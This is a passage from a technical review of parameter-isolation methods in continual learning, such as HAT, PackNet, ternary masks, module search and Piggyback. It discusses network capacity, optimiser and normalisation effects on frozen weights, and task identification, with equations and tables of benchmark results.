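More recent measurements also indicate that isolation methods run short of capacity, but most cover only average performance. In three runs reported in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PackNet trained on ten simulated robot tasks in sequence. Its forward transfer was −0.086, meaning that it learned new tasks less well than a network reset before each one. It forgot nothing, so its low average success rate of 0.292 must come from poor learning, but the averages don't show whether it learned later tasks less well than early ones.

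Wang and colleagues give more direct evidence for HAT by tracking its record of used units in one layer of a fully connected network. The record filled up rapidly as tasks were added. They then changed HAT so that training could slightly alter frozen weights, with larger changes when little capacity was left. This caused some forgetting, but once the network had reached its capacity limit, accuracy gains on new tasks outweighed the losses on old ones and average accuracy rose. The advantage was greatest on long sequences of tasks.

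Some newer methods freeze fewer weights per task. *Mastering Continual Reinforcement Learning through Fine-Grained Sparse Network Allocation* (2025) freezes only the weights trained on a task and leaves the others available. This slows the loss of capacity, but the frozen share still grows with each new set of tasks.

Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar (2026) report that their method, SPARS, keeps more than 60% of a network's parameters available for future tasks on TinyImageNet. SPARS selects one group of important weights shared by all tasks. It freezes some weights and penalises, rather than prevents, changes to those near the important ones. The 60% figure is not directly comparable with PackNet's capacity, because no earlier task uses PackNet's free weights, whereas old tasks may still depend on some of the weights available in SPARS. Training those weights can change the old tasks' answers.

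*Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* tests its method on sequences of up to 50 tasks made from CIFAR-100. The method adds parameters with every task, so these runs don't show what happens when a fixed network runs out of capacity. After 20 tasks it had 3.62 million parameters, fewer than the 11.23 million of the replay methods it was compared with.

Capacity can also be measured by the lowest error a network can reach on its tasks, rather than by its number of free parameters. *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning* (Chakraborty and Raghavan, 2025) uses this definition and finds that a network becomes less able to represent new tasks when tasks keep changing. The experiments used replay and froze no weights, so a network can lose capacity in this sense even while all its parameters remain trainable.

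## How freezing prevents interference, and when it fails

A frozen weight keeps its value however full the network becomes, but interference can still occur. Later training can change what the network computes for an old task, old features can make a new task harder to learn, and the network can use the wrong subnetwork at test time. Freezing prevents only the first of these, and only if everything the old task depends on stays fixed, not just its weights.

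### The gradient rule in HAT

HAT learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each unit and records the highest value that any task so far has given it. During training on a new task, it multiplies the gradient $g_{ij}$ of each weight by a factor that depends on the units at its two ends:

$$g'_{ij} = \big[1 - \min(a_i, a_j)\big]\,g_{ij}$$

Here $a_j$ is the recorded value of the lower (sending) unit, and $a_i$ is that of the upper (receiving) unit. Wang and colleagues describe the factor in brackets as an adjustment rate for each weight. The weight cannot change when this rate is 0 and trains normally when it is 1.

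Suppose two neighbouring layers have two units each, and task A uses the first unit in each. The recorded values are then 1 and 0 in both layers. The last column of the table shows a stricter rule, explained below.

| Weight | Recorded values of its two units | HAT's factor | Under a strict one-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower unit 1 to upper unit 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | Frozen |
| Lower unit 2 to upper unit 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | Fixed at zero |
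| Lower unit 1 to upper unit 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | Trainable |
| Lower unit 2 to upper unit 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | Trainable |

HAT freezes only the first of these four weights, because task A doesn't depend on the other three. When the network runs task A, the gate of lower unit 2 is 0, so that unit sends nothing to upper unit 1. The gate of upper unit 2 is also 0, so the two weights leading into it have no effect.

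The same reasoning applies to each layer in turn. If the active units in one layer give the same outputs as before, and their weights to the active units in the next layer have not changed, the active units in the next layer also give the same outputs. Task A has its own output layer, so its final answer for any image stays the same. The argument assumes that gates are exactly 0 or 1 and that nothing else about the active units changes.

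WSN and the method in *Towards Redundancy-Free Sub-networks in Continual Learning* don't need the minimum over two units, because their combined mask already has one entry for each weight.

### Why old units must not read new ones

In the small example, HAT can train the weight from lower unit 2 to upper unit 1, although task A uses upper unit 1. Suppose that for some image, lower unit 1 outputs 2 and its frozen weight is 1.5, so upper unit 1 receives 3. Suppose also that lower unit 2 outputs 4 for the same image, and that training on task B sets its weight to −1. With both lower units active, upper unit 1 now receives 3 − 4 = −1. Task A's gates turn off lower unit 2, so upper unit 1 receives 3 again when the network runs task A.

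So the frozen weight preserves task A's answer only if the network also applies task A's mask at test time. The same is true of PackNet, where a single filter can contain weights from several tasks, so Mallya and Lazebnik mask the weights at test time to make each filter match the one the task was trained with.

A network can avoid this dependence on masks if new units may take input from old ones but not the reverse. Progressive networks have this one-way rule built in. Mallya and Lazebnik also used it in their experiment with whole filters, by setting to zero every weight that led from a freed filter to a retained one.

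The strict one-way rule leaves fewer weights trainable than HAT does. In the table, task B can train three weights under HAT but only two under the strict rule. Between two larger layers with half the units in each in use, HAT leaves about 75% of the weights trainable, and the strict rule leaves 50%.

### Three conditions for each feature

Masana, Tuytelaars and van de Weijer, in *Ternary Feature Masks*, state the protection in terms of features, meaning the outputs of units or filters. They point out that a single binary mask is not enough. If it switches a feature on for both use and training, reusing an old feature also means changing it. If it switches both off, the new task cannot use the feature at all. Their method therefore gives each feature one of three conditions:

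- Normal: the network uses the feature and trains it. This applies to features added for the current task.
- Forward only: the network uses the feature but does not change the weights behind it. This applies to old features while the network learns or runs a newer task.
- Masked: the network neither uses nor trains the feature. This applies to newer features when the network runs an old task.

A weight is trainable if either feature it connects is new. In the small example, this freezes one weight and leaves three trainable, as in HAT. Old features may receive input from new ones while the network runs a new task, but the masked condition removes that input when the network runs the old task again.

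HAT learns which units each task uses. With ternary masks, Masana and colleagues instead add a group of features to each layer for every new task and let the task use all the old features too. Like HAT's masks, ternary masks are small. Each entry takes two bits, and AlexNet, the image network in several of the paper's experiments, has only 9,344 features.

### Momentum and weight decay can move frozen weights

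Most software freezes a weight by setting its gradient to zero. But the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, may still change the weight.

One cause is momentum, which adds part of the previous step, commonly 90%, to each new one. If a weight's gradient becomes zero when the task changes, the weight still moves by 0.9 times its last step, then 0.81 times, and so on, for a total of nine times that step. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) describes the same mixing of old and new gradients in ordinary sequential training and includes experiments without momentum.

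The remedy is to clear the optimiser's memory between tasks. *HAT-CL* (Duan, 2023) presents a software library that applies HAT's rule automatically, and the library's notes on PyPI recommend restarting the optimiser after every task. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) did this in experiments with a simulated robot arm, resetting the running averages of past gradients kept by their optimiser, Adam, for each task.

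Weight decay is potentially more harmful because it continues throughout training. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, usually to reduce overfitting. As PyPI's *HAT (Hard Attention to the Task) Modules for Continual Learning* explains, the optimiser adds a multiple of the frozen weight's value to its gradient after HAT has set that gradient to zero, so the weight still moves.

For example, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a decay setting of 0.0005, each step removes 0.0025% of the weight. After 40,000 steps, about 37% of its original value would be left. The package notes therefore warn against using weight decay with HAT, including the built-in decay in optimisers such as AdamW. Alternatively, masking the final weight change instead of the gradient would stop both decay and leftover momentum.

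Serrà and colleagues trained HAT with plain gradient descent, which has no momentum, so their results don't show how much damage these effects can do. A network that uses HAT's rule but is trained with AdamW could forget old tasks even if the rule itself is correct.

### Normalisation statistics and shared biases

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs to a standard average and spread. During training, it uses the average and spread of the current batch of images, and keeps running averages of both for use at test time. These running averages change whenever data passes through the network in training mode, even if every gradient is zero.

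Suppose a unit's output has an average of 2 and a spread of 1 on task A. If an image produces a raw output of 3, the normalised value is (3 − 2)/1 = 1. If training on task B then moves the running average to 6 and the running spread to 2, the same image gives (3 − 6)/2 = −1.5. Task A's later layers now receive −1.5 instead of 1, although none of the weights has changed.

PackNet freezes batch normalisation's running averages and its trainable scale and shift parameters after the first task, so later tasks must use statistics from the first task's data. Mallya and Lazebnik tested this on VGG-16 with batch normalisation, with ImageNet as the first task. The table shows how much higher PackNet's error was than that of separate networks, with the same pruning ratios in both columns.

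| Task | Without batch normalisation (points) | With frozen batch normalisation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 3.15 | 2.06 |
| Cars | 4.11 | 1.28 |
| Flowers | 1.44 | 1.41 |

So frozen statistics did little harm in this case, but all these tasks use ordinary photographs, whose statistics are probably similar to ImageNet's. Tasks with very different images would be a harder test.

The main alternative is to give each task its own normalisation values. Mallya and Lazebnik found that this lowered the error further, but they preferred to avoid storing four extra lists of numbers per layer for every task. Duan's library stores a separate copy for each task, and does the same for layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales each example on its own and has no running averages, but it usually has trainable parameters that a later task could change.

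Biases can also cause interference, because changing a unit's bias affects every task that uses the unit. Wołczyk and colleagues froze all biases after the first task, as in the original PackNet. *ConSense* (2025), a method for recognising human activity from WiFi signals, instead sets the gradients of both the weights and the bias to zero for each unit it marks as stable.

### Gates that are only almost closed

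HAT's gates are never exactly 0 or 1. At the usual sharpness of $s_{\max} = 400$, an embedding value of 0.01 gives a gate of 0.982. A weight between two such units still trains at 1.8% of the normal rate. An embedding value of −0.01 gives a gate of 0.018, which lets 1.8% of the unit's output into the old task. HAT leaves that unit's weights almost completely free to train, so a new task can change the output that leaks through.

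Serrà and colleagues tried a schedule that raises the sharpness to infinity. The gates then become binary and HAT forgets nothing, but the results were worse than with the ordinary schedule. They suggest that intermediate gate values may be an advantage, since a user may accept some forgetting so that later tasks can adapt the weights.

Masana and colleagues measured this forgetting on sequences of four tasks from three small image collections. The table gives the average loss on the first three tasks, calculated from their results for each task, and the final average accuracy on all four.

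| Method | Flowers: loss (points) | Flowers: accuracy (%) | Birds: loss (points) | Birds: accuracy (%) | Human actions: loss (points) | Human actions: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 26.9 | 14.7 | 18.9 | 25.3 | 6.1 | 28.0 |
| HAT | 13.3 | 24.2 | 0.9 | 24.4 | 1.9 | 28.9 |
| PackNet | 0 | 41.8 | 0 | 42.1 | 0 | 34.1 |
| Ternary masks | 0 | 43.3 | 0 | 46.2 | 0 | 38.0 |

HAT forgot little on birds and actions but a great deal on flowers, where one task lost 28.5 points. This may be because the flower dataset is small. HAT sharpens its gates batch by batch, and each flower task had only about seven batches of training images per pass, compared with about 14 for actions and 21 for birds, so the gates may have had too little time to settle near 0 or 1. Masana and colleagues also tuned $s_{\max}$, and a low value would also keep the gates from settling near 0 or 1.

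Duan's results show that HAT can prevent interference almost perfectly. A ResNet learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes as five tasks of two classes each. Accuracy on the first task was 99.65% after it was learned and had not changed after the fifth, and the other tasks also kept their accuracy to two decimal places. Duan then erased the parameters that only the first task used. Accuracy on that task fell to 50%, chance level for two classes, while accuracy on the other four stayed the same.

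Wołczyk and colleagues tested PackNet on a longer sequence of 20 robot tasks (ten tasks, each learned twice). Average forgetting was 0.00, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.01, while ordinary fine-tuning lost 0.73 of a possible 1. The interval has some width because the robot's success varies between trials. PackNet's masks are binary, and they also froze the biases and normalisation parameters and reset the optimiser, so the experiment addressed each of the problems described above.

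### Frozen features can hinder a new task

None of these safeguards helps when a new task must use unsuitable old features. PackNet makes each new task use the old weights, and if one of them adds an unwanted signal to a unit, training on the new task cannot change that weight or switch it off. Training can only adjust free weights from other units to cancel the signal, which works fully only if those units' outputs rise and fall in step with it.

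Wołczyk and colleagues tested for this kind of harm with sequences of three robot tasks, A, B and C. They chose tasks so that learning A first helped with C, while learning B first helped less or hurt. A network that retains what it learned from A should learn C at least as well after A and B as after A alone. But learning B in between reduced the benefit of A even with PackNet, which kept A's weights intact. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that having to use B's weights may be enough to cause the harm.

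*Mitigating the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Neural Networks via Shared Extractors* (2025) describes a similar problem in networks that grow with each task. These networks' frozen feature extractors never adapt to new data and often produce irrelevant features that harm later learning.

Masana and colleagues let each task rescale and shift old features without changing the weights that produce them. A feature $x$ becomes $\gamma x + \beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are specific to the task. This raised average accuracy by 1.3 points on flowers but only 0.1 on birds and 0.3 on actions. The adjustment helps when an old feature is nearly right, but it cannot make an irrelevant feature useful.

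Freezing also prevents old tasks from improving with later data, and the missed improvement can be large. When Masana and colleagues trained a network jointly on all four flower tasks, accuracy on the first was 24.3 points higher than after training on that task alone. They argue that avoiding forgetting largely makes up for this, because sequential methods rarely improve old tasks in practice. *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (2026) aims both to avoid forgetting and to improve old tasks. It combines binary task masks with orthogonal weight updates, which are meant to keep changes for one task from disturbing another.

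### An unknown task removes the guarantee

In class-incremental learning, where the network has to find the right mask by itself, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{right class}) = P(\text{right task}) \times P(\text{right class} \mid \text{right task})$$

Freezing protects only the network's accuracy once the task is known, not its ability to identify the task. In Duan's experiment, accuracy averaged 97.6% over the five tasks when the network knew which task each image came from. If it had to guess the task at random, accuracy would fall to 19.5%. To reach 90%, it would have to identify the right task for about 92% of the images. Each added task gives the network another wrong subnetwork it could choose, so accuracy on an old task can fall even if that task's own subnetwork hasn't changed.

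One approach is to run the image through every subnetwork and accept the most confident answer. This takes one pass per task, as Masana and colleagues note, and the confidence scores may not be comparable. A subnetwork trained only to tell 0 from 1 has to divide its confidence between those two answers, so it may assign high confidence to 1 when given a 7. *Isolation and Impartial Aggregation* therefore adjusts the scores of separately trained classifiers before combining them.

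Newly learned features can also cause confusion between tasks. A subnetwork trained to separate cats from cars may learn to detect fur, and so also respond to dogs from an earlier task. *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2025) describes how new features can collide with frozen old ones in this way and cause misclassification. *Mitigating Interference in the Knowledge Continuum through Attention-Guided Incremental Learning* (Bhat, Renjith et al., 2025) identifies separating classes from different tasks as the main remaining difficulty, even though forgetting can be almost zero when the task is known.

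*Continual Prune-and-Select* (2022) tests two ways of choosing a subnetwork. One picks the subnetwork with the largest output. The other estimates how important each connection is for the test images and compares these estimates with those recorded from each task's training data. The second way needed about 60 test images at a time to identify the task well, so it is little use when images from different tasks arrive one by one. Continual Prune-and-Select also gets worse with many tasks, because few connections remain and the right task is harder to select.

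### Training each subnetwork to recognise unfamiliar inputs

*A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (Kim, Ke and Liu, 2022) introduces a method called MORE. It adds small trainable modules to a large pretrained image model and protects them with HAT's masks. Each task has its own output layer, called a head, which is trained to assign images that do not belong to the task to one extra class.

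While a new task trains, stored images from earlier tasks serve as examples of this extra class. Unlike in ordinary replay, the new task's head learns from these images what to reject. The first tasks have few or no stored images to learn from, so their heads would be worse at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. After each new task, MORE therefore retrains the old heads with images from later tasks, while keeping the features behind them frozen. Retraining the heads can still change the network's answers on old tasks.

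At test time, MORE runs the image through every task and leaves out the extra class. It then chooses the class $y$ and task $k$ with the highest value of

$$p(y \mid x, k)\, s^k(x)$$

The first term is the head's confidence in class $y$ for image $x$. The second is larger the closer the image's features are to those of the nearest class in task $k$. MORE measures this closeness by the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a class's features normally vary. For example, a confidence of 0.7 with a closeness score of 0.5 gives 0.35, which ranks below a confidence of 0.6 with a closeness score of 0.9, which gives 0.54.

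MORE only has to compare these scores, whereas SupSup, a 2020 method, searches for the right mask at test time. Kim and colleagues report higher class-incremental accuracy than the best earlier methods. They removed data that might overlap with the new tasks from the pretrained model's training set, so that the model would not already be trained on their classes. But MORE needs stored images, which parameter isolation does not otherwise require.

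*MIND* (Bonato, Pelosin and colleagues, 2023) does not store images. It trains a subnetwork for each task using distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs, and also adapts the batch normalisation layers to each task. Its accuracy in class-incremental learning was about 6% higher than that of earlier methods without replay. This suggests that better training of the subnetworks can help even when the task is unknown.

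### Running all the subnetworks together

*From task-aware to task-agnostic parameter isolation for incremental learning* (Vicente-Sola, Kirkland and colleagues, 2025) presents Low Interference Feature Extraction Subnetworks (LIFES). This method trains one subnetwork per task but uses all of them at once at test time, so it doesn't need to select a mask. It also works without stored images or a pretrained network.

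If no mask switches off the newer units, their signals can reach the older subnetworks, as in the example where upper unit 1 received −1 instead of 3. LIFES removes connections that cause interference between subnetworks. It also uses weight standardisation, which rescales the weights themselves and so keeps no running averages of the data for a later task to shift.

These steps keep the subnetworks from interfering with one another but do not make their outputs comparable. To make them comparable, LIFES adds lateral classifiers during training, which push the features of different classes further apart. Vicente-Sola and colleagues consider these classifiers the most promising part of the method and describe its overall results as competitive with those of other methods that do not receive task labels.

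## Reusing frozen modules and adding new ones

A new task uses up capacity only where it needs parameters that no earlier task has frozen. Suppose that every task uses a share $c$ of the network, and that each task after the first takes a fraction $r$ of its parameters from the frozen part. The capacity after $t$ tasks is then

$$C_t = 1 - c - (t-1)\,c\,(1-r)$$

If $c$ is 10%, the network is full after 10 tasks without reuse, after 19 tasks with 50% reuse, and after 46 with 80%.

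The formula also gives a rough estimate of reuse in Kang and colleagues' tests of WSN. All 40 TinyImageNet tasks together used little more than a fifth of the network, so the average task after the first must have taken about 97% of its weights from earlier tasks. For the 100 Omniglot tasks, the figure is nearly 99%.

### Module reuse in PathNet

PathNet's search has no built-in bias toward reusing modules, since its fitness score treats new and frozen ones alike. Paths still overlap by chance. If two paths each use three randomly chosen modules out of the ten in a layer, they share 0.9 modules on average in that layer.

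Robin's *Martijho-PathNet-Experiments*, a page on a University of Oslo wiki, compares PathNet's reuse with random selection. The page is a student's working notes for a master's thesis, and *User:Martijho* dates the thesis draft to April 2018. The notes mostly describe trends in plots, so they are weaker evidence than a finished study.

In the first experiment, PathNet used fully connected modules and learned to distinguish the digit 3 from 4, then 1 from 2. It reused fewer modules for the second task than random selection would have. Reuse was especially low in the first layer, although the first layers of image networks usually learn the most general features. The student suspects the cause is the fully connected modules, whose neurons are tied to particular pixels. The tasks may also have been so easy, and free modules so plentiful, that training a new module took little longer than adapting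 to an old one.

The second experiment used convolutional modules and two tasks of five digits each. PathNet still tended to train new modules, but the tendency was weaker. High reuse was more common when PathNet had also searched for the first task's path than when the student had trained one random path. A module trained as part of many paths may be easier to combine with new modules.

### Choosing between old and new modules

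Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, let the network grow and search explicitly for the best mix of old and new modules. With $N$ modules in each of $L$ layers, and one module per layer in each path, there are $N^L$ possible paths. For 100 modules in each of seven layers, that is $10^{14}$. Their method reduces this to seven candidates:

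1. Run the new task's images through the network of every past task, and record the features just before the output layer.
2. With each set of features, classify the images by the labels of their five nearest neighbours. The past task whose features give the highest accuracy counts as the most similar, and only its modules are available for reuse.
3. Add one new module with random weights to every layer.
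4. Form the candidate paths. Each uses old modules up to a certain layer and new modules from there on.
5. Train the new modules of each candidate separately, with the old ones frozen. Keep the candidate with the highest accuracy on a set of validation images.
6. Freeze the new modules of the winning path and add them to the library. Discard the others.

The number of candidates doesn't grow with the number of tasks learned, but step 1 gets slower with each task because it needs a pass through every past network. A version of the method that uses less compute trains all candidates together with shared new modules and learns which path to choose by reinforcement learning, but it is less accurate.

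Under the rule in step 4, some changes add many more parameters than others. The main test network has about 607,000 parameters. A new output layer adds only 650, while replacing the last three modules adds about 153,000, a quarter of the network. The first module has only 1,856 parameters, but replacing it means replacing everything above it. Veniat and colleagues chose this rule because they expected related tasks to differ more often in their answers than in their images.

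### Streams that test when reuse helps

Veniat and colleagues also built a benchmark, CTrL, from seven image datasets. It has five short sequences of tasks, or streams, each ending in a task designed to test one kind of transfer. In four of them, the last task is a variant of the first, with four unrelated tasks in between. In the fifth, all the tasks are unrelated.

The table gives the accuracy on the last task. The "frozen first network" is the network trained on the first task, with only a new output layer added for each later task.

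| Last task | Separate network (%) | Frozen first network (%) | Progressive network (%) | Module search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task again, with a tenth of the data | 36 | 71 | 65 | 72 |
| First task again, with ten times the data | 71 | 43 | 54 | 72 |
| First task with new background colours, 50 examples | 60 | 39 | 70 | 62 |
| First task with its labels shuffled, a tenth of the data | 37 | 70 | 62 | 70 |
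| Unrelated task, 4,000 examples | 71 | 29 | 56 | 70 |

Reuse roughly doubled accuracy when the network had already learned nearly the same task from more data. When the new task had plenty of its own data, reusing old features could greatly reduce accuracy. On the unrelated task, the frozen first network had to classify photographs using features learned from 400 images of handwritten digits, and its accuracy was 42 points lower than a separate network's.

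The progressive network lost 15 points on the same task, although it had a full set of new modules to train. Veniat and colleagues attribute this loss to its connections from all the old modules, which were irrelevant to the task. Kushawaha and colleagues' 2026 design addresses the same problem with gates that training can close. The module search avoids it by using only new modules when no old ones help, and its accuracy was never more than a point below that of a separate network.

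HAT also did badly on the unrelated task, with 50% accuracy. A much wider version reached 61%, which suggests that a shortage of free units caused much of the low accuracy. The module search reached 65% when it used the same type of network as HAT.

The search rule fails in the third row. Only the background colour of the digits had changed, so a new first module would have been enough. A network that froze everything except its first layer reached 95%, but the module search could not replace the first module without replacing the rest, so it did little better than a separate network.

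The choice of past task also matters. When Veniat and colleagues picked it at random, the search shared no modules, and accuracy on the last task fell by about 20 points in the first stream and 30 in the stream with shuffled labels. Module size had a smaller effect. Merging the seven modules into three larger ones lowered accuracy by about 10 points in the stream with shuffled labels, while splitting the seven further made no difference.

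On an older benchmark, ten tasks of ten classes from CIFAR-100, the method shared almost no modules between tasks. It took 24.3 MB, against 24.4 MB for ten separate networks and 133.8 MB for a progressive network. Veniat and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being fairly distinct and each having a lot of data. The selection in step 5 probably contributes, since it compares only accuracy. It chooses a path with many new modules even if that path is only slightly more accurate, whereas under a penalty like HAT's, the gain in accuracy would have to outweigh the penalty for the added modules.

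### One hundred tasks

The long CTrL stream has 100 tasks of five classes each. Large tasks have up to 5,000 training images and small ones have 25. Small tasks make up half of the first 33, three quarters of the next 33, and all of the rest, so a network increasingly has to rely on what it learned from earlier tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 57 | 243.7 |
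| Frozen first network | 43 | 2.6 |
| Penalty (an online form of EWC) | 27 | 7.4 |
| Module search, cheaper version | 68 | 158.6 |
| Module search | 75 | 102.0 |

The module search used 42% as much memory as a separate network for each task and improved accuracy by 18 points. Training took about seven times as much computation, though the seven candidates can train in parallel.

This stream favours reuse. About three quarters of the tasks have only 25 training images, which is too few to train a good separate network. In Veniat and colleagues' published example, all 100 tasks come from five datasets, and tasks 19 and 20 contain the same five digits. The CIFAR-100 result suggests that the network would grow faster with unrelated tasks or more data.

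HAT, whose size is fixed, scored 24% on the long stream. The widest version that fit in one graphics card's memory took up 285 MB and scored 32%. It forgot nothing, so it must have learned many tasks badly. The module search reached 75% with the same type of network, but by then it had grown to 1,803 MB, more than six times the size of the wide HAT, so its lead reflects the extra parameters as well as a better choice of what to reuse.

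### Robot tasks that come back

An exact repeat of an old task should need no new parameters. Continual World, the 2021 robot benchmark on which Wołczyk and colleagues measured PackNet's forgetting, tests this by running the same ten tasks twice. PackNet gives each task a fixed share of the parameters, even if the task repeats an earlier one. If the 20 shares are equal, the ten repeats take up half the network.

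Forward transfer here has the same learning-curve scale as in Malagón and colleagues' tests, with 0 for no gain over training from scratch.

| Method | Transfer, first ten tasks | Transfer, ten repeats | Transfer, all 20 | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| PackNet | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| EWC | – | – | −0.17 | 0.60 |

PackNet and plain fine-tuning had similar forward transfer, but only PackNet could still do most of the tasks at the end. PackNet was also the only continual-learning method tested, besides fine-tuning, that had positive transfer in both halves of the sequence.

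However, PackNet's transfer was far below what the tasks allow. Wołczyk and colleagues trained a network on every pair of tasks and measured how much the first task helped with the second. If each task in the sequence gained as much as it did from its most helpful predecessor in these pairwise tests, average transfer would be 0.46. PackNet reached 0.19, and its transfer was slightly lower on the repeated tasks than on the first ten, even though its frozen weights already contained a solution to each repeated task.

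The training procedure partly explains this. At the start of each task, the learning program deletes its stored experience and collects new data by taking random actions. Training on this data lowers performance at first, even if the robot can already do the task. The program also uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how good an action is. Wołczyk and colleagues protected only the network that controls the robot, so the critic had to relearn each repeated task.

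PackNet's forward transfer was no better in the 2026 comparison on ten other robot tasks, where it was slightly negative.

### Opening a new path when the old one is saturated

PackNet and PathNet freeze weights after every task. Rajasegaran, Hayat and colleagues (2019), in *An Adaptive Random Path Selection Approach for Incremental Learning*, instead let several tasks train the same path and freeze it only when a measure of saturation passes a threshold. Their network, Adaptive RPS-Net, has eight modules in each layer, and each path uses one module per layer. A skip connection also carries each layer's input past its modules.

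The measure starts from the Fisher information, which EWC also uses to estimate how sensitive the network's answers are to each parameter. For each parameter, the method takes the highest value that any stored image from past tasks gives. An average over all images would hide a parameter that matters a great deal to just one task. The saturation coefficient then compares late and early layers of the path:

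$$\mu_{\text{sat}} = \log\left(\frac{\text{average total sensitivity of the last ten layers}}{\text{average total sensitivity of the first ten layers}}\right)$$

The method uses a ratio because the sensitivities shrink during training, so their absolute size is not very informative. With natural logarithms, a coefficient of 2 means the late layers are about 7.4 times as sensitive as the early ones. The coefficient doesn't measure how many parameters old tasks need, so it is not a measure of saturation in the sense of having few free parameters.

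When the coefficient passes the threshold, the method freezes the current path and draws eight new ones at random. It trains all eight on the next task, with any frozen modules left unchanged, and keeps the best.

Choosing paths at random may be good enough. On five small digit tasks, Rajasegaran and colleagues got 96.52% accuracy with random paths and 96.32% with tournament selection, the kind of evolutionary search PathNet uses. Tournament selection needed about ten generations to match random selection.

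On CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks, switching paths after every second task required five paths and gave 59.93% accuracy. Using the saturation measure to decide when to switch, with a threshold of 2, required only three paths and gave 59.15%.

Growth slows because a new random path tends to reuse more modules as more of them are frozen. If the winning paths were completely random, five of them would occupy 3.9 modules per layer on average, instead of the five they would occupy without overlap. After ten tasks the network had 72 million parameters, compared with 933 million for a progressive network and 21 million for iCaRL, whose network has a fixed size.

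Freezing accounts for only part of Adaptive RPS-Net's accuracy. The method also replays 2,000 stored images and uses distillation to preserve the network's earlier outputs. In a test of an earlier version without the saturation rule, a single path scored 37.97%. Distillation, with a weight that increases over time, raised this to 51.76%. Using multiple paths raised it to 58.48%, contributing about a third of the total gain.

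The network needs these additions because it works without task labels. At test time it runs every module that any task has used, so new paths can interfere with old tasks.

### Combining frozen models from 124 image tasks

In *Multipath Agents for Modular Multitask ML Systems*, Gesmundo (2023) started from a system that already had a path for each of 124 image-classification tasks, with many of these paths sharing modules. The method improves an existing path by running it alongside up to two complete paths from other tasks, instead of building a new path from individual modules.

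All these paths stay frozen. Each supporting path has a connector, a small trainable layer that turns the path's features into class scores for the main task. A second small layer, the router, sets the weight of each path for each image. With two supporting paths, the main path starts with a weight of 0.8 and the others with 0.1 each. The connectors start at zero, so at first they add nothing to the class scores.

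Ordinary training often leaves the supporting paths unused. The main path works well from the start, so the router gives it more weight. The connectors then receive weaker training signals and hardly improve, so the router continues to give them little weight. Gesmundo prevented this by leaving the router's weights out of the calculation that trains the connectors. Without this change, eight of ten runs ended up using only the main path.

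On ImageNet, the main path alone was 86.66% accurate. Combining paths raised this to an average of 87.19% over ten runs, with only the connectors and the router trained. The gain is small, and it requires running two or three large models instead of one. Choosing different weights for each image seems to matter little, because simply adding up the scores gave 87.11%, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

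Choosing supporting paths gets harder as the system grows. The other 123 paths form up to 7,503 pairs, and each run tried only 240 models. Gesmundo found that the best combinations often included a path trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. Fixing this path as the first choice gave 87.26%, and the search reached its best results sooner. Gesmundo's search had no equivalent of Veniat and colleagues' similarity test, which might have found such a path directly.

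### Smaller networks for each task

Bakshi, Pattanaik and Srinivasan (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, return to training a separate network for every task, but these specialists are small, with about 2.8 million parameters each. A fusion step then merges each specialist's features into a shared model. This step computes a novelty score, which measures how far the new task is from what the shared model already represents. It gives very different tasks their own channels and lets similar tasks reuse existing ones.

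After ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the system had 28.1 million parameters, a quarter of the 112.0 million in ten copies of the full network. Ten specialists of 2.8 million parameters each add up to about 28 million, so almost all of the reduction must come from making each network smaller, and the total still grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Veniat and colleagues' results on a long stream of tasks are better evidence that reuse itself can slow growth.

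The specialists are frozen after training, but the complete system still forgets. In class-incremental tests, its forgetting after ten tasks was 57.92%. Accuracy was 71.16% on the last task and 11.94% on the worst one. Bakshi and colleagues note that freezing guarantees only that the specialists' parameters stay the same. The system's answers on earlier tasks also depend on the fusion layers and the shared classifier, which continue to change.

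Forgetting was worse with the comparison methods, at 73.44% for the best of them, which used replay. The difference was larger when the network learned both CIFAR-100 and satellite images. The new system retained 42.5% of its accuracy on the satellite images, while the best of the other methods retained about 1%. The other methods used fixed-size networks with fewer parameters, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from isolating the tasks and how much from the additional capacity.

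## Learning more tasks when no free weights remain

A network with no free weights can learn more tasks by adding modules, but then it keeps growing. If its size has to stay fixed, it can keep all its weights unchanged and learn only which of them to use for the new task. Or it can free up some weights for the new task, which reduces accuracy on old tasks somewhat.

### Piggyback: a new mask over trained weights

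Frozen weights can compute many different functions, depending on which of them are switched on. A filter with weights (0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1) can act as (0.1, 0, 0, 1) or (0, 0.9, −0.5, 0), and four weights allow 16 such combinations. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik used this to add tasks to a network trained on ImageNet without changing its weights.

For each new task, Piggyback gives every weight $w_{ji}$ a trainable number $r_{ji}$. The weight is on if this number reaches a threshold $\tau$:

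$$m_{ji} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r_{ji} \ge \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,m_{ji}\,x_i$$

The threshold is 0.005 and all the numbers start at 0.01, so training begins with the complete ImageNet network and switches weights off from there. A hard threshold has no useful slope. Like WSN, Piggyback therefore uses the straight-through estimator and applies the gradient for the mask directly to the number behind it:

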